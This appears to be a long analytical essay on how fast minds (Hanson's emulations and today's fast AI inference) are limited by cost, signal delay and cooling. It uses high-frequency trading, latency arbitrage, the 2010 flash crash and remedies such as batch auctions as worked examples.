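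The clumping depends on ems needing live conversation. They could instead exchange written messages, which don't require a common speed. But a kilo-em whose colleague at k = 1 takes an hour to reply waits 42 subjective days, so messages would weaken the incentive to share a speed without removing it. A fast em could also hold slow conversations through a copy if it could merge with the copy afterwards, but Hanson assumes that ems won't be able to merge copies whose experiences have diverged, at least for an important period after emulation becomes possible.

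Ems that have become too inflexible to compete can retire to a much slower speed, which Hanson describes as very cheap. At the costs in the table, the money needed to run an em at k = 1,000 for one calendar year would run it at a millionth of human speed for 500 million years. But the em would live only 500 subjective years, compared with 1,000 at the higher speed, because half the money would go to storage. A retiree that wants as much subjective time as possible should therefore not slow down that far.

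Slowing down makes more sense for a retiree that wants to see the distant future, or that expects computing to get cheaper and plans to speed up again then. Either way, its survival depends on society staying stable and paying for its storage. Grace writes that at the very slowest speeds "immortality looks a lot like dying". At the middle estimate of the floor, a thousand calendar years would pass in about three subjective seconds.

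### What AI companies charge for speed

AI companies already sell speed. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word, and companies usually charge by the million tokens. In September 2026, two of the strongest models wrote at about the same rate. *Claude Fable 5.1*, from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, lists 62 tokens a second for Anthropic's model, and Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 62 for OpenAI's. Both models cost $50 per million tokens of output. The successor to Fable 5.1 costs $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

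Faster service costs more per token. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists 84 tokens a second for $100, about a third more speed for twice the price. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees large customers more than 80 tokens a second for $60. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed, at $40 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $50 for the older Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.8 price is double the $25 standard rate that The Decoder reported. Fast mode for the earlier Opus 4.6 cost six times the standard rate for the same 2.5-fold speedup.

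On the flat part of Hanson's cost curve, a token would cost the same at any speed. Language models' tokens cost more at higher speeds, mainly because users share the hardware. To write a token, a graphics processor has to fetch the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory. One fetch can serve many users at once. Suppose the fetch takes four milliseconds and each user adds a tenth of a millisecond. With 160 users, writing one token for each takes 20 milliseconds, so each user gets 50 tokens a second and the machine produces 8,000. With ten users, it takes five milliseconds. Each user gets 200 tokens a second, but the machine produces only 2,000, so each token costs four times as much. Even a single user who paid for the whole machine would get only 244 tokens a second.

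Splitting a model across more processors speeds it up only to a point, because the processors must synchronize after every layer, and beyond some number of them the model gets slower (Cerebras, 2026). Cerebras, which makes specialized AI chips, builds each chip from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside 900,000 processor cores, which keeps the weights close to the circuits that use them. GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so it runs on several in sequence. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a top speed of 750 tokens a second on these chips, up to 14 times the standard rate. In August, OpenAI had not yet announced a price for this service (Diario TI, *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol*).

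Graphics processors are closer behind than Cerebras's explanation might suggest. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports speeds of up to eight times Astra's standard rate on Nvidia's chips. The standard rate is 62 tokens a second, so the top speed would be about 500.

### Why tokens per second are not a speed ratio

At 750 tokens a second, a model writes about 34,000 words a minute, 225 times as fast as people speak. This does not show that the model has k = 225, because a token does not correspond to a fixed amount of brain time or thought.

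Making a model write faster speeds up its work by a smaller factor. Cerebras compared the fast and standard versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on professional tasks, such as legal and financial documents, and found that the fast version finished 5.6 times sooner. If its token rate was really 14 times higher, writing took about 88% of the original time, and other steps, such as running tools, took the rest. Even infinitely fast writing would then make the work less than nine times faster. On exam questions, where writing takes up more of the time, the fast version finished 6.9 times sooner.

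The number of tokens per task also varies. In *Anthropic*, Artificial Analysis' comparison of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5.2 averages 5.5 minutes per task at its lowest effort setting and 41.8 at its highest. The model mostly spends the extra time writing more tokens, and its score rises from 54 to 65. A better model may need less time without writing any faster. In OpenAI's simulations of computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75, and Astra completed more tasks correctly.

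## Signal delay and the size of fast communities

Hanson's limit of 15 kilometers for kilo-ems comes from a short formula, which also gives the limit for other speeds and other kinds of exchange.

### The distance formula

Suppose two minds a distance D apart exchange signals at the speed of light, c, about 300,000 kilometers a second. A question and its answer together travel 2D, which takes 2D/c seconds of calendar time. While it waits, a mind with speed ratio k lives through k × 2D/c subjective seconds. If T is the longest subjective round trip it will tolerate, the other mind can be no farther away than

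D = cT / 2k.

Hanson thinks ems can meet well in virtual reality as long as signal delays are shorter than their reaction times. If T is a tenth of a second and k = 1,000, the formula gives 15 kilometers, which is Hanson's figure. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Henson (2012) allows a delay of two subjective seconds, which he considers the most that people would accept on the telephone. At k = 1,000,000, this gives 300 meters.

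Henson and Hanson assume different tolerable delays as well as different speeds. With Henson's limit of two subjective seconds, kilo-ems could talk across 300 kilometers, while Hanson's limit of a tenth of a second would confine minds at k = 1,000,000 to 15 meters. If the two minds run at different speeds, the formula uses the faster one's k, because that mind has the longer subjective wait.

The table gives subjective round-trip delays for light traveling in a straight line. The San Francisco row uses the one-way time of 32 microseconds from *Towards Imperceptible Latency* (2013).

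| Between | Distance | k = 1 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ends of a large building | 100 m | 0.67 μs | 0.67 ms | 0.67 s |
| Two sides of San Francisco | 9.7 km | 64 μs | 0.064 s | 64 s |
| New York and London | 5,600 km | 37 ms | 37 s | 10 hours |
| Opposite sides of the Earth | 20,000 km | 0.13 s | 2 min 13 s | 1.5 days |
| Earth and Moon | 384,000 km | 2.6 s | 43 min | 30 days |
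| Earth and Mars at their closest | 55 million km | 6 min | 4.2 days | 11.6 years |
| Earth and Mars at their farthest | 400 million km | 44 min | 31 days | 85 years |

Real delays on Earth are longer because light in an optical fiber travels at about 70% of its speed in a vacuum, according to Sandberg. This reduces Hanson's 15 kilometers to 10.5 and Henson's 300 meters to 210. A kilo-em in New York would wait at least 53 seconds for an answer from London, rather than 37. Cables also take detours, and routing equipment adds further delays. ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, already advises against designing programs that constantly exchange messages over long distances. The Moon and Mars rows need no correction, because radio waves with a clear path travel at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum.

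Henson's delays for k = 1,000,000 are too long. He gives three days for the far side of the Earth and two months for the Moon, both twice the correct value. For the far side of the Earth's orbit he gives 2,169 years, which he thinks is too long for a single political community. The correct delay is 63 years, which is longer than most careers, but people in a government who asked a question might live to get the answer.

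### Conversation and correspondence

How far apart minds can live depends on what they need to do together. The same formula applies to e-mail and video, but the acceptable delay differs. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, points out that a minute's delay is usually acceptable for an e-mail but not for a frame of video.

| Kind of exchange | Subjective round trip T | Greatest distance at k = 1,000 | At k = 1,000,000 |
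|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting in virtual reality | 0.1 s | 15 km | 15 m |
| Telephone call | 2 s | 300 km | 300 m |
| Quick written messages | 1 minute | 9,000 km | 9 km |
| An answer by the next day | 1 day | 13 million km | 13,000 km |
| An answer within a month | 30 days | 390 million km | 390,000 km |

Negotiating, teaching and handling an emergency as a team all need the conditions in one of the first two rows. A mathematician who sends colleagues a finished draft once a subjective year could work anywhere on Earth even at k = 1,000,000, where the longest round trip takes a subjective day and a half. Kilo-ems could do such work from the Moon.

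Correspondence also needs bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second. Someone who reads 240 words a minute takes in about 190 bits a second if each word has six characters of eight bits. At k = 1,000,000 the same reader takes in 190 million bits per calendar second, so a link carrying a billion bits a second could supply only five such readers. A fast community would therefore store its own copy of anything that many of its members want to read.

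Henson treats the limit on conversation as a limit on a whole culture. In *Henson On Ems*, Hanson objects that people had integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and that many separate cultures exist today even though almost anyone can phone anyone else. He adds that city size has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour than on how far they can talk.

Some evidence supports the point about commuting. In *The Fundamental Importance of Marchetti's Constant*, Goff (2024) describes the Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti's finding that most preindustrial villages had a radius of about 2.5 kilometers. Someone walking at five kilometers an hour can go that far and back in an hour. The calculation is the same as for fast minds, with walking speed in place of c and an hour in place of T.

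But Hanson's objection is stronger for cultures than for em cities. He expects ems to meet in virtual reality without moving their brains, so signal delay would be the main thing separating them. The need to converse without long delays could then limit the size of an em city, even though it never limited human cities.

### How many minds fit

Henson takes the size of one mind's computer from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, who estimated it at about the volume of a coffee cup. Henson rounds this to a cube ten centimeters wide, so 100 minds fit in a square meter. He arranges them in a single layer on a hollow sphere 300 meters across, so that no two are more than 300 meters apart. The sphere has an area of about 283,000 square meters, so it holds 28 million minds.

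In *Henson On Ems*, Hanson describes these spheres as having a *radius* of 300 meters and rounds their population to 30 million. A full shell of that radius would hold 113 million, and minds on opposite sides would wait four seconds for an answer. A flat disc of the same radius holds 28 million, because its area equals the surface area of Henson's smaller sphere. Everyone on the disc can talk comfortably with the mind at the center, but minds at opposite edges also wait four seconds.

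The count depends heavily on the other assumptions. Under Hanson's stricter limit of a tenth of a second, Henson's sphere would be 15 meters across and hold about 71,000 minds. Hanson says the ten-centimeter figure could be far off.

If minds are arranged in a single layer, each tenfold increase in speed cuts the population a hundredfold. Henson calculates 2.8 billion minds at k = 100,000 and only 2,800 at k = 100,000,000, which he calls an oligarchy enforced by physics. By comparison, a flat disc 15 kilometers across, with one layer of ten-centimeter cubes, would put nearly 18 billion kilo-ems within a tenth of a subjective second of one another.

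### Cooling

Henson's sphere could hold 14 billion minds if filled, but he puts only a single layer on its surface because each mind gives off 20 kilowatts of heat and needs cold water beside it. One liter of water a second, warming by about five degrees Celsius, carries that heat away. Cooling 28 million minds takes 28,000 cubic meters a second, more than the average flow of the Mississippi, so Henson puts his community in the deep ocean.

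Twenty kilowatts is also optimistic. At k = 1,000,000, it corresponds to 0.02 watts at human speed. An emulation that performs 10¹⁸ operations per subjective second would give off 2.9 watts at that speed, even at Landauer's minimum, which is about 150 times more. Henson's minds would need either a much simpler emulation or reversible hardware.

The difficulty gets worse with size, because heat grows with volume while the surface it escapes through grows more slowly. A city twice as wide in every direction makes eight times the heat but has only four times the surface. Sandberg's 1999 paper calculates the largest possible radius for a ball that cools only by radiation. If each cubic meter gives off P watts and the surface can reach 1,000 kelvins, the limit is 170/P kilometers. Packed solid, Henson's minds give off 20 million watts per cubic meter, so the limit is 8.5 millimeters, too small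 for even one of them. If kilo-ems give off a thousandth as much heat, the limit is 8.5 meters.

*A Future Of Pipes* (Hanson, 2013) argues that a city can avoid this limit by piping cold fluid through its interior. Large pipes carry the fluid in from the surroundings and branch into smaller ones until some run close to every computer. A matching set carries the heated fluid out. The fluid may be a slurry of ice and water that leaves close to boiling. A kilogram of slurry that starts half frozen would remove about 28 times as much heat as a kilogram of Henson's water, but the hardware would have to work at nearly 100 °C.

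Hanson expects pipes to fill about half of the city, and he gets there by a short calculation. Suppose a processor costs h a year to rent and runs at clock speed s. On reversible hardware, the cost of power and cooling rises with the square of the speed, so call it es². The processor does an amount of work proportional to s, and each unit of work costs

h/s + es.

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which is why Hanson splits the computing bill evenly. He thinks pipes and the space for them are the main part of the cooling bill, so he gives them about half of the volume too. That volume estimate is rough, because a dollar's worth of pipe may not take up the same space as a dollar's worth of computer.

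Pipes take up a larger share of a larger city. Hanson says that this share rises by the same amount each time the city's volume doubles, if pressure, temperature and heat per cubic meter stay the same. The share grows slowly, but it can't grow indefinitely. If pipes filled half of a city and each doubling added five percentage points, they would fill all of it after ten doublings, when the city was about a thousand times larger.

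Animals face a similar problem. According to *Beyond Biology*, a large animal's blood system would have to take up a larger share of its body to supply each cell as fast as a small animal's does. Mammals from mice to elephants are all about 8% blood, and the large ones deliver resources to each cell more slowly. A city can raise the pressure by paying for stronger pumps, which an animal can't easily do.

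Whether growth is worthwhile depends on what a city gains from being larger. Hanson uses a common model in which the value a city produces grows somewhat faster than its size, so it eventually outgrows the slowly rising cost of cooling. Cities today show such gains. In Preposterous Universe's *Luis Bettencourt on the Universal Properties of Self Organizing Cities* (2026), an interview with a researcher who studies cities, the host notes that a city of double the size produces more than double the patents.

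Power may be a tighter limit than plumbing. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined billions of uploads in a single high-rise, each with a body seven millimeters tall and about 260 times human speed. He gave each one 16 watts. A billion of them would use 16 gigawatts in one building, about the output of 16 large nuclear reactors.

### Larger cities or faster residents

Space near the center of an em city would be expensive, and Hanson expects the hardware there to be denser and the buildings taller. Faster ems would live there, along with those whose work depends on many other people. But the very fastest would often live at the edge, probably because they can't hold a live conversation across the city and so gain little from a central location. Since em speeds clump around certain values, a city might have separate districts for different speeds.

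Hanson's *Em City By Combo Auction* proposes assigning locations through an auction in which people bid on bundles of conditions, such as a certain volume, a certain amount of cooling and a maximum communication distance from particular neighbors. This suits a city of fast minds because a cheap, cool site is worth little to an em whose colleagues are too far away to talk to.

As a city grows, its residents must run more slowly if they are all to stay within talking distance. In a flat city of constant density, the width grows with the square root of the population, so top speed must fall by the same factor. If the population doubles, residents at k = 1,000 must slow to about k = 700.

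The city still gets as much thinking for its money as before, and more people are in contact with one another. But each project takes 41% longer in calendar time unless more minds can share the work, so a city competing to finish first might prefer to stay small.

The formula can also run backward, from the size of a community to its speed. Henson (2024), in *Upload/Download*, applies this idea to Tabby's Star, which dims irregularly. If the object that blocks its light were a data center, he writes, a signal would take about 2.5 seconds to cross it. Minds that tolerated a two-second round trip across the whole object could run at only k = 0.4. (Most astronomers think the object is dust.)

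### Back to the age before the telegraph

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI, argues that very fast minds would again face long communication delays, as people did before the telegraph. He divides a message's travel time by the duration of the brain's quickest steps, about a millisecond. When a messenger needed months to cross a continent, the ratio was over a billion. Languages and cultures split because groups invented new words and customs faster than these could spread. A message now crosses the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds, so the ratio is a few hundred, and cultures have begun to converge. At k = 1,000,000, the ratio would rise above a hundred million, and Cannell expects cultures to drift apart again.

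At k = 1,000,000, a delay of a quarter of a second becomes about three subjective days. That is faster than the Pony Express, which took around ten days to carry mail from Missouri to California, but far slower than a telegram. At k = 1,000, the same delay is only four minutes, so Hanson's kilo-ems would communicate at roughly the speed of the telegraph. Cannell also considers k = 1,000,000,000, where the delay is eight years and he expects conditions something like prehistory, but emulations are unlikely to run that fast.

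Cultures drift apart because of time as well as distance, and fast minds live through a great deal of time. The Indo-European languages, which include English, Russian and Hindi, descend from a language spoken about 6,000 years ago. Minds at k = 1,000,000 would live through 6,000 years in a little over two days. Even kilo-ems would live through them in six years, on a planet where a message reaches anyone within a few subjective minutes. Fast minds' speech might change more slowly than ours did, because they have recordings and need not die and be replaced by children who learn the language afresh.

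Political unity might suffer before language does. Sandberg observes that an empire fails when a rebellious province can entrench itself before the capital's army arrives. If thinking speeds up but messages don't, provinces have more time to prepare. The usual remedy is to give local governors more power, which also makes it easier for them to break away.

Cannell's critics reply that minds need not wait idly. Someone who expects an answer in three days can work on something else, and one reader of Henson's article suggested running a thousand times as many projects at once. A software mind could also pause until the answer arrived. It would feel no delay, but it would miss whatever happened at home in the meantime. At k = 1,000,000, a pause for one exchange between New York and London would last ten hours of its neighbors' subjective time.

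Slowing down to talk has the same drawback on a larger scale. A mind that dropped from k = 1,000,000 to k = 1,000 for an hour's conversation would spend 3.6 calendar seconds on it, while its colleagues lived 42 days. It could instead move closer to the person it wanted to see, and Henson suggests keeping about a tenth of a community's computers empty for such visits. Moving is easy within one sphere but slower between continents. If a mind takes up 10¹⁴ bytes, about one for each synapse, a link that carries 80 trillion bits a second takes ten seconds to send it, which is 116 days for friends running at k = 1,000,000.

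A community can avoid delays in reading distant libraries by storing copies of them locally. Jason Resch, who took part in the same 2024 discussion as Henson, would extend the idea to people by keeping copies of large populations, perhaps all of humanity, in each local cluster, so that everyone would have everyone else nearby. But the copies would begin to differ as soon as they started living, and if ems can't merge diverged copies, as Hanson assumes, each cluster would end up with its own version of humanity. Having these copies nearby would make separation pleasant, but would probably speed up the drift that worries Cannell.

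Only a general slowdown would keep everyone in one community. If all the minds on Earth ran at k = 1,000 or less, none would wait much more than three subjective minutes for an answer through fiber. But any group that broke an agreement to slow down would get more thinking done in the same calendar time.

### Space travel

Distances in space are so much larger that even moderate mental speedups make the delays hard to bear. *If Uploads Come First* predicted that space colonization would seem slower and more forbidding to fast uploads, and Hanson's later book predicts that the em era will strongly discourage it. A seven-month trip to Mars lasts almost 600 subjective years at k = 1,000. *From Horseback to Centauri* compares the 40-minute round trip of a radio message to Mars with communication in the era of Darwin and Wallace. Wallace's letters to Darwin from what is now Indonesia took two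 or three months, so the comparison suits kilo-ems, for whom 40 minutes last 28 days, much better than people.

Cannell concludes that fast civilizations will turn inward, because the resources for a voyage to another star would do more good if used for better computers at home, and each increase in speed makes the voyage look worse. Sandberg adds that fast change brings more uncertainty and makes people discount the future more steeply, so projects such as settling other planets may never seem worth finishing.

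Impatience is the weakest part of this case, because travelers can pause themselves for the voyage. Once a machine at the other end is ready to receive them, they can also travel as radio signals. A mind could reach Mars this way in at most 22 minutes and notice nothing during the trip. Only the first machines, which don't get bored, need to make the slow journey.

The argument that resources have better uses at home is stronger, but it can only delay expansion. In Hanson's forecast the em economy doubles about every month, and few voyages could match such returns. But 22 years at that rate would multiply output by nearly 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth at home has to slow long before then, which makes the matter and energy of other worlds attractive again. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to reach the nearest star,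 so the slowdown would come before it arrived.

Some communities could settle space even if most didn't want to. Suppose a thousand communities have drifted apart and each independently has a 1% chance of wanting to settle space. The chance that none of them does is about 1 in 23,000. Cannell's two predictions are therefore in tension, because the more fast cultures diverge, the less likely they are all to stay at home. They would all stay only if some power could stop the few that wanted to leave, and long delays would make such a power hard to maintain.

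The settlers would lose touch with home. At k = 1,000,000, exchanging messages with a ship ten light-years away would take 20 million subjective years, which Henson calls ridiculous. But Tim Freeman replied in a comment under Henson's article that growth does not require organization. If each community founds more than one new community equally inclined to spread, they will fill the universe with computers even if they never communicate. Freeman expected the result to be "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms".

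## High-frequency trading as a working example

Very fast and very slow actors already trade on the same stock exchanges. High-frequency trading firms run programs that react within millionths of a second, while a person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button. The slower participants include pension funds and private savers. Exchanges keep precise records of who did what and when, so researchers can measure how much the speed difference costs slower traders.

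### How an exchange matches orders

Most modern exchanges run a *limit order book*. A limit order names a share, a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. When an order to buy arrives, the exchange checks whether anyone is already offering to sell at that price or less. If so, the two trade at the waiting order's price. If not, the new order joins the book and waits. When several waiting orders could fill a new one, the exchange picks the one with the best price, breaking ties in favor of the order that has waited longest. A trader can cancel a waiting order until someone trades with it. The exchange handles orders and cancellations for each share one at a time, in the sequence it receives them.

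Market makers are firms that keep offers open both to buy and to sell. Suppose one offers to buy 1,000 shares at £9.99 and to sell 1,000 at £10.01. If a seller and a buyer both turn up, the firm earns the *spread* of two pence a share. Then a related price jumps elsewhere, and every professional can see that the share is worth £10.05. The market maker tries to cancel its offer at £10.01 while another firm tries to buy at that price. If the buy order arrives five microseconds (millionths of a second) before the cancellation, the buyer pays £10,010 for shares worth £10,050, and the market maker loses £40. At a penny of profit per share, it has to trade 4,000 shares with ordinary customers to earn that back.

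This is *latency arbitrage*, or sniping. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) showed that it works even when everyone has the same information. Suppose five equally fast firms, including the market maker, see the news at the same instant. The exchange has to process one message first, so the market maker avoids a £40 loss only one time in five and loses £32 on average. Each of the other firms gains £8 on average, and a firm that is ten microseconds slower gains nothing. Firms therefore pay for speed, and market makers cover their losses by quoting wider spreads to everyone.

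### Towers, rooftops and barges

In one well-studied race, traders try to profit from brief price gaps between the E-mini, a futures contract traded in Chicago, and SPY, a fund traded near New York. Both follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The Richmond Fed's summary of research by Budish and colleagues, based on data from 2005 to 2011, reports that the two prices move almost perfectly together over a minute or a day, but that the correlation disappears over a millisecond. *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage* (2022) quotes the same research as finding that about 89% of the chances to profit began with a price change in Chicago. Budish and colleagues valued the trade at about $75 million a year. Competition had only raised the speed a firm needed to catch these opportunities, without making them smaller or rarer.

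Light takes 3.93 milliseconds to cover the 730 miles between the Chicago and New Jersey markets, according to *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014). Light is slower in optical fiber, so the trip would take 5.6 milliseconds even through a perfectly straight cable. Firms therefore built chains of microwave towers, which bring the time close to the 3.93-millisecond minimum. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013) found that New Jersey's markets responded to news from Chicago after 4 to 10 milliseconds, depending on the channel.

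Much smaller distances matter close to an exchange. Light in a fiber covers only about a kilometer in five microseconds, so firms rent space for their computers inside the exchange's building, and some have put equipment on the roof. Signal delay crowds trading programs together for the same reason it would crowd fast minds together.

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2010), in *Relativistic statistical arbitrage*, calculated where to put a computer that trades on two distant exchanges at once. Light takes 36.2 milliseconds to get from New York to Tokyo, as *Transmission of market orders through communication line with relativistic delay* (2020) notes, so the location makes a difference. Let *a* be the speed at which prices at exchange A return to normal after a disturbance, and *b* the speed at exchange B. With some simplifying assumptions, the best site lies a fraction

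b / (a + b)

of the way from A to B. If prices at A recover twice as fast, the computer belongs a third of the way along. Wissner-Gross and Freer mapped these sites for every pair of 52 major exchanges and found many of them at sea. Science News' *Trading places* mentions an empty lot in Uzbekistan and a barge off southern Chile.

A computer at such a site can help a trader prove that two orders offset each other. A trader who buys at A and sells the same amount at B risks little overall, but each exchange sees only half of the deal and may demand a large deposit. A computer in between can send both orders at once, and a local auditor can certify to each exchange that the matching order is on its way. The computer does not get news from A to B any sooner, since the signal still has to cover the whole distance, and computers at the two ends could carry out any prearranged plan just as fast.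 The usefulness of these sites therefore depends on deposit rules as well as on the speed of light.

### A race a minute in London

Ordinary market data do not show who lost a race, because they record only messages that changed the order book. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead used the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic, which Britain's financial regulator had demanded under its legal powers. The data consist of 2.2 billion messages about shares in 350 large companies, over 43 trading days from August to October 2015. They include the failure messages that identify the losers. The exchange sends an expired-order message to a firm that tries to snipe an old price too late, and a rejection to a market maker that cancels too late.

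Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants went after the same share at the same price, some succeeded and some failed, and the second message came too soon to be a response to the first. To meet the last condition, the second message had to arrive within a window that averaged about 200 microseconds. This window was the time the exchange took to process the first message plus 29 microseconds, the fastest reaction in the data. A 29-microsecond reaction is about 8,600 times faster than a human's. Even a kilo-em, with a reaction time of 250 microseconds, would lose these races to far simpler programs.

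A share in one of the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day on average, or about one a minute. The most common gap between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived first lost because the exchange's equipment took slightly longer to pass it on. All of a share's races together filled 0.043 seconds of the day, yet 22% of trading by value took place in them. Coincidence can't explain the number of races, since messages arriving at random would have produced fewer than four such near-ties a day.

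Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both the wins and the losses. They form a speed tier, but unlike Hanson's clumps of ems, which mostly deal with their own kind, they trade more with slower participants than with each other. In 48% of race trading by value, one of the six took an offer from a slower participant, and in 32% they traded among themselves. Slower participants tried to cancel in 8% of the races that involved their offers, compared with 35% for the six. Aquilina and colleagues guess that by the time the slower firms noticed the news, they had usually learned that someone had already taken their offer.

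The average race was worth only about £2. Together, the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Latency arbitrage added about £53 to investors' costs for every million pounds they traded outside the races. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating it would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

These results depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as simultaneous.

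| Longest gap that counts as a race | Races per large share per day | Share of trading by value | Fall in trading costs without races | Worldwide stakes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 7% | $2.3 billion |
| About 200 microseconds (main estimate) | 537 | 21% | 17% | $4.8 billion |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 42% | $8.4 billion |

A longer window includes races between less advanced firms, but it may also include firms that were responding to the first message. The worldwide figures are even rougher because they apply the result from one exchange to countries whose markets work differently. On the other hand, they leave out futures, bonds and currencies, where the same races occur.

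### Price swings too fast for people

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, argued that faster trading produces new kinds of behavior, because people can no longer intervene. They searched price records for sudden swings. By the definition in *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013), a crash of this kind is a run of at least ten price drops without a rise, adding up to 0.8% or more within a second and a half. Counting both crashes and upward spikes, Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 between 2006 and 2011. (*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), an earlier version, describes this as more than one per trading day. Even spread over six full years, it is about twelve.)

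Crashes shorter than about 0.65 seconds and spikes shorter than about 0.95 seconds were especially frequent. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as a change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. They reason that few strategies can run that fast, so many programs end up doing the same thing at once.

A shortage of waiting orders might explain many of the swings more simply. If only a few offers wait at each price, one large order can use up the offers at ten different prices within milliseconds, without any program reacting to another. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared such swings in American shares across different years and concluded that liquidity, the supply of waiting orders, plays the dominant role. Both explanations may be partly right, since similar programs may also withdraw their orders together.

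*Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* suggests that small swings might build up to a large crash, because market volatility rose as the cumulative number of these swings rose. This is weak evidence, since a cumulative count can only go up and will therefore correlate with anything else that rose in the same years.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

The official account of the largest such episode is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by the CFTC and the SEC, the American regulators for futures and shares. At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion. The company set the program to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price.

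High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, but they don't keep large holdings. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that the combined net holdings of these traders and the slower market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Together they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. The 9% rule was also flawed because volume rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, so the program sells faster even though no new buyer has appeared.

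By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), chairman of the exchange's parent company, told the Senate that the price had just dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

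Individual shares kept falling. The Dow Jones index lost 573 points in five minutes and reached a low 9.16% below the previous day's close, according to the SEC. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. Many of these trades came from private investors' stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a certain level. Such an order is a simple fast delegate that acted in time but couldn't check whether the price made sense. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal.

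Fast traders do not seem to have caused the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that they kept trading in their usual way while prices fell, whereas the slower market makers did not. But the fast traders' usual way included buying up the last offers at the old price just before the price rose, and it did nothing to stop the fall. Most of the decline in the E-mini took 13 minutes, which was long enough for people to step in, and only the last half second was too fast for them.

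### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose to end the races by replacing continuous trading with an auction every tenth of a second. The exchange collects all orders during the interval, then finds a single price at which supply meets demand. In the earlier example, the market maker would have until the end of the interval to cancel its offer at £10.01. If it didn't, the other firms would have to outbid one another for the shares, which would push the price toward £10.05. A ten-microsecond advantage would help only if the news came just before the deadline, which has a one in ten thousand chance of happening.

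A tenth of a second is shorter than a person's reaction time, so human investors would hardly notice the change. Batch auctions are also an old technique. Exchanges commonly open the day with one, and Taiwan's stock exchange ran on auctions a few seconds apart until 2020. In Europe, Cboe has offered auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second alongside continuous trading since 2015.

Aquilina and colleagues calculated their predicted 17% saving from measured race profits, and no exchange has tested it by switching to auctions. In a letter to the futures regulator, Budish and colleagues added that auctions would attract more waiting orders, which should make small flash crashes less likely. This fits Henrichs and colleagues' finding about liquidity. The main obstacle to switching may be commercial, since fast firms and others that profit from the race have good reason to keep the current system.

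### Speed bumps

A speed bump delays orders on their way into the exchange. Delaying every message equally doesn't change which firm arrives first. Some proposals therefore delay only orders that take an existing offer, so that a market maker's cancellation can overtake them. The Investors' Exchange delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, but during that time its computer updates certain waiting orders whose prices follow the wider market.

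In the London data, 86% of attempts to cancel by firms outside the top six came within three milliseconds of the start of the race. A one-sided delay of that length would have let those attempts succeed. It might also have prompted more of them, since slower firms would no longer have found their offers already gone.

Critics object that an offer becomes less firm if its owner gets extra time to withdraw it. When an investor sends orders to several exchanges at once, the owner of the offer behind the speed bump may withdraw it as soon as the orders on the other exchanges trade. American regulators approved the Investors' Exchange in 2016 but turned down a one-sided delay at Cboe's EDGA exchange in 2020. In 2021, Aquilina and colleagues saw no broad consensus among regulators.

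Investors can also time their own orders. If an investor sends parts of a large order to a near and a far exchange at once, the near exchange receives its part first, and a fast trader can then reach the far one before the rest of the order does. *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage* calculates how long to hold back one of the two orders. Because travel times vary unpredictably, the best delay differs from the one most likely to make the orders arrive together.

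### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops trading after a large or sudden move. The five-second pause of May 2010 worked much like a single long batch auction. Traders could place, change and cancel orders, but nothing traded until the exchange had found a new opening price. Five seconds is enough time for a program to react 170,000 times, and for a person to notice that something has happened but hardly to decide what to do about it. People had decided what to do in advance, when they wrote the rule. (Governments with very fast subjects might need similar automatic rules.)

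The recovery after the pause is encouraging, but we can't tell from one case what would have happened without it. The pause also covered only one market, and shares kept falling elsewhere. The fall was too small to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker.

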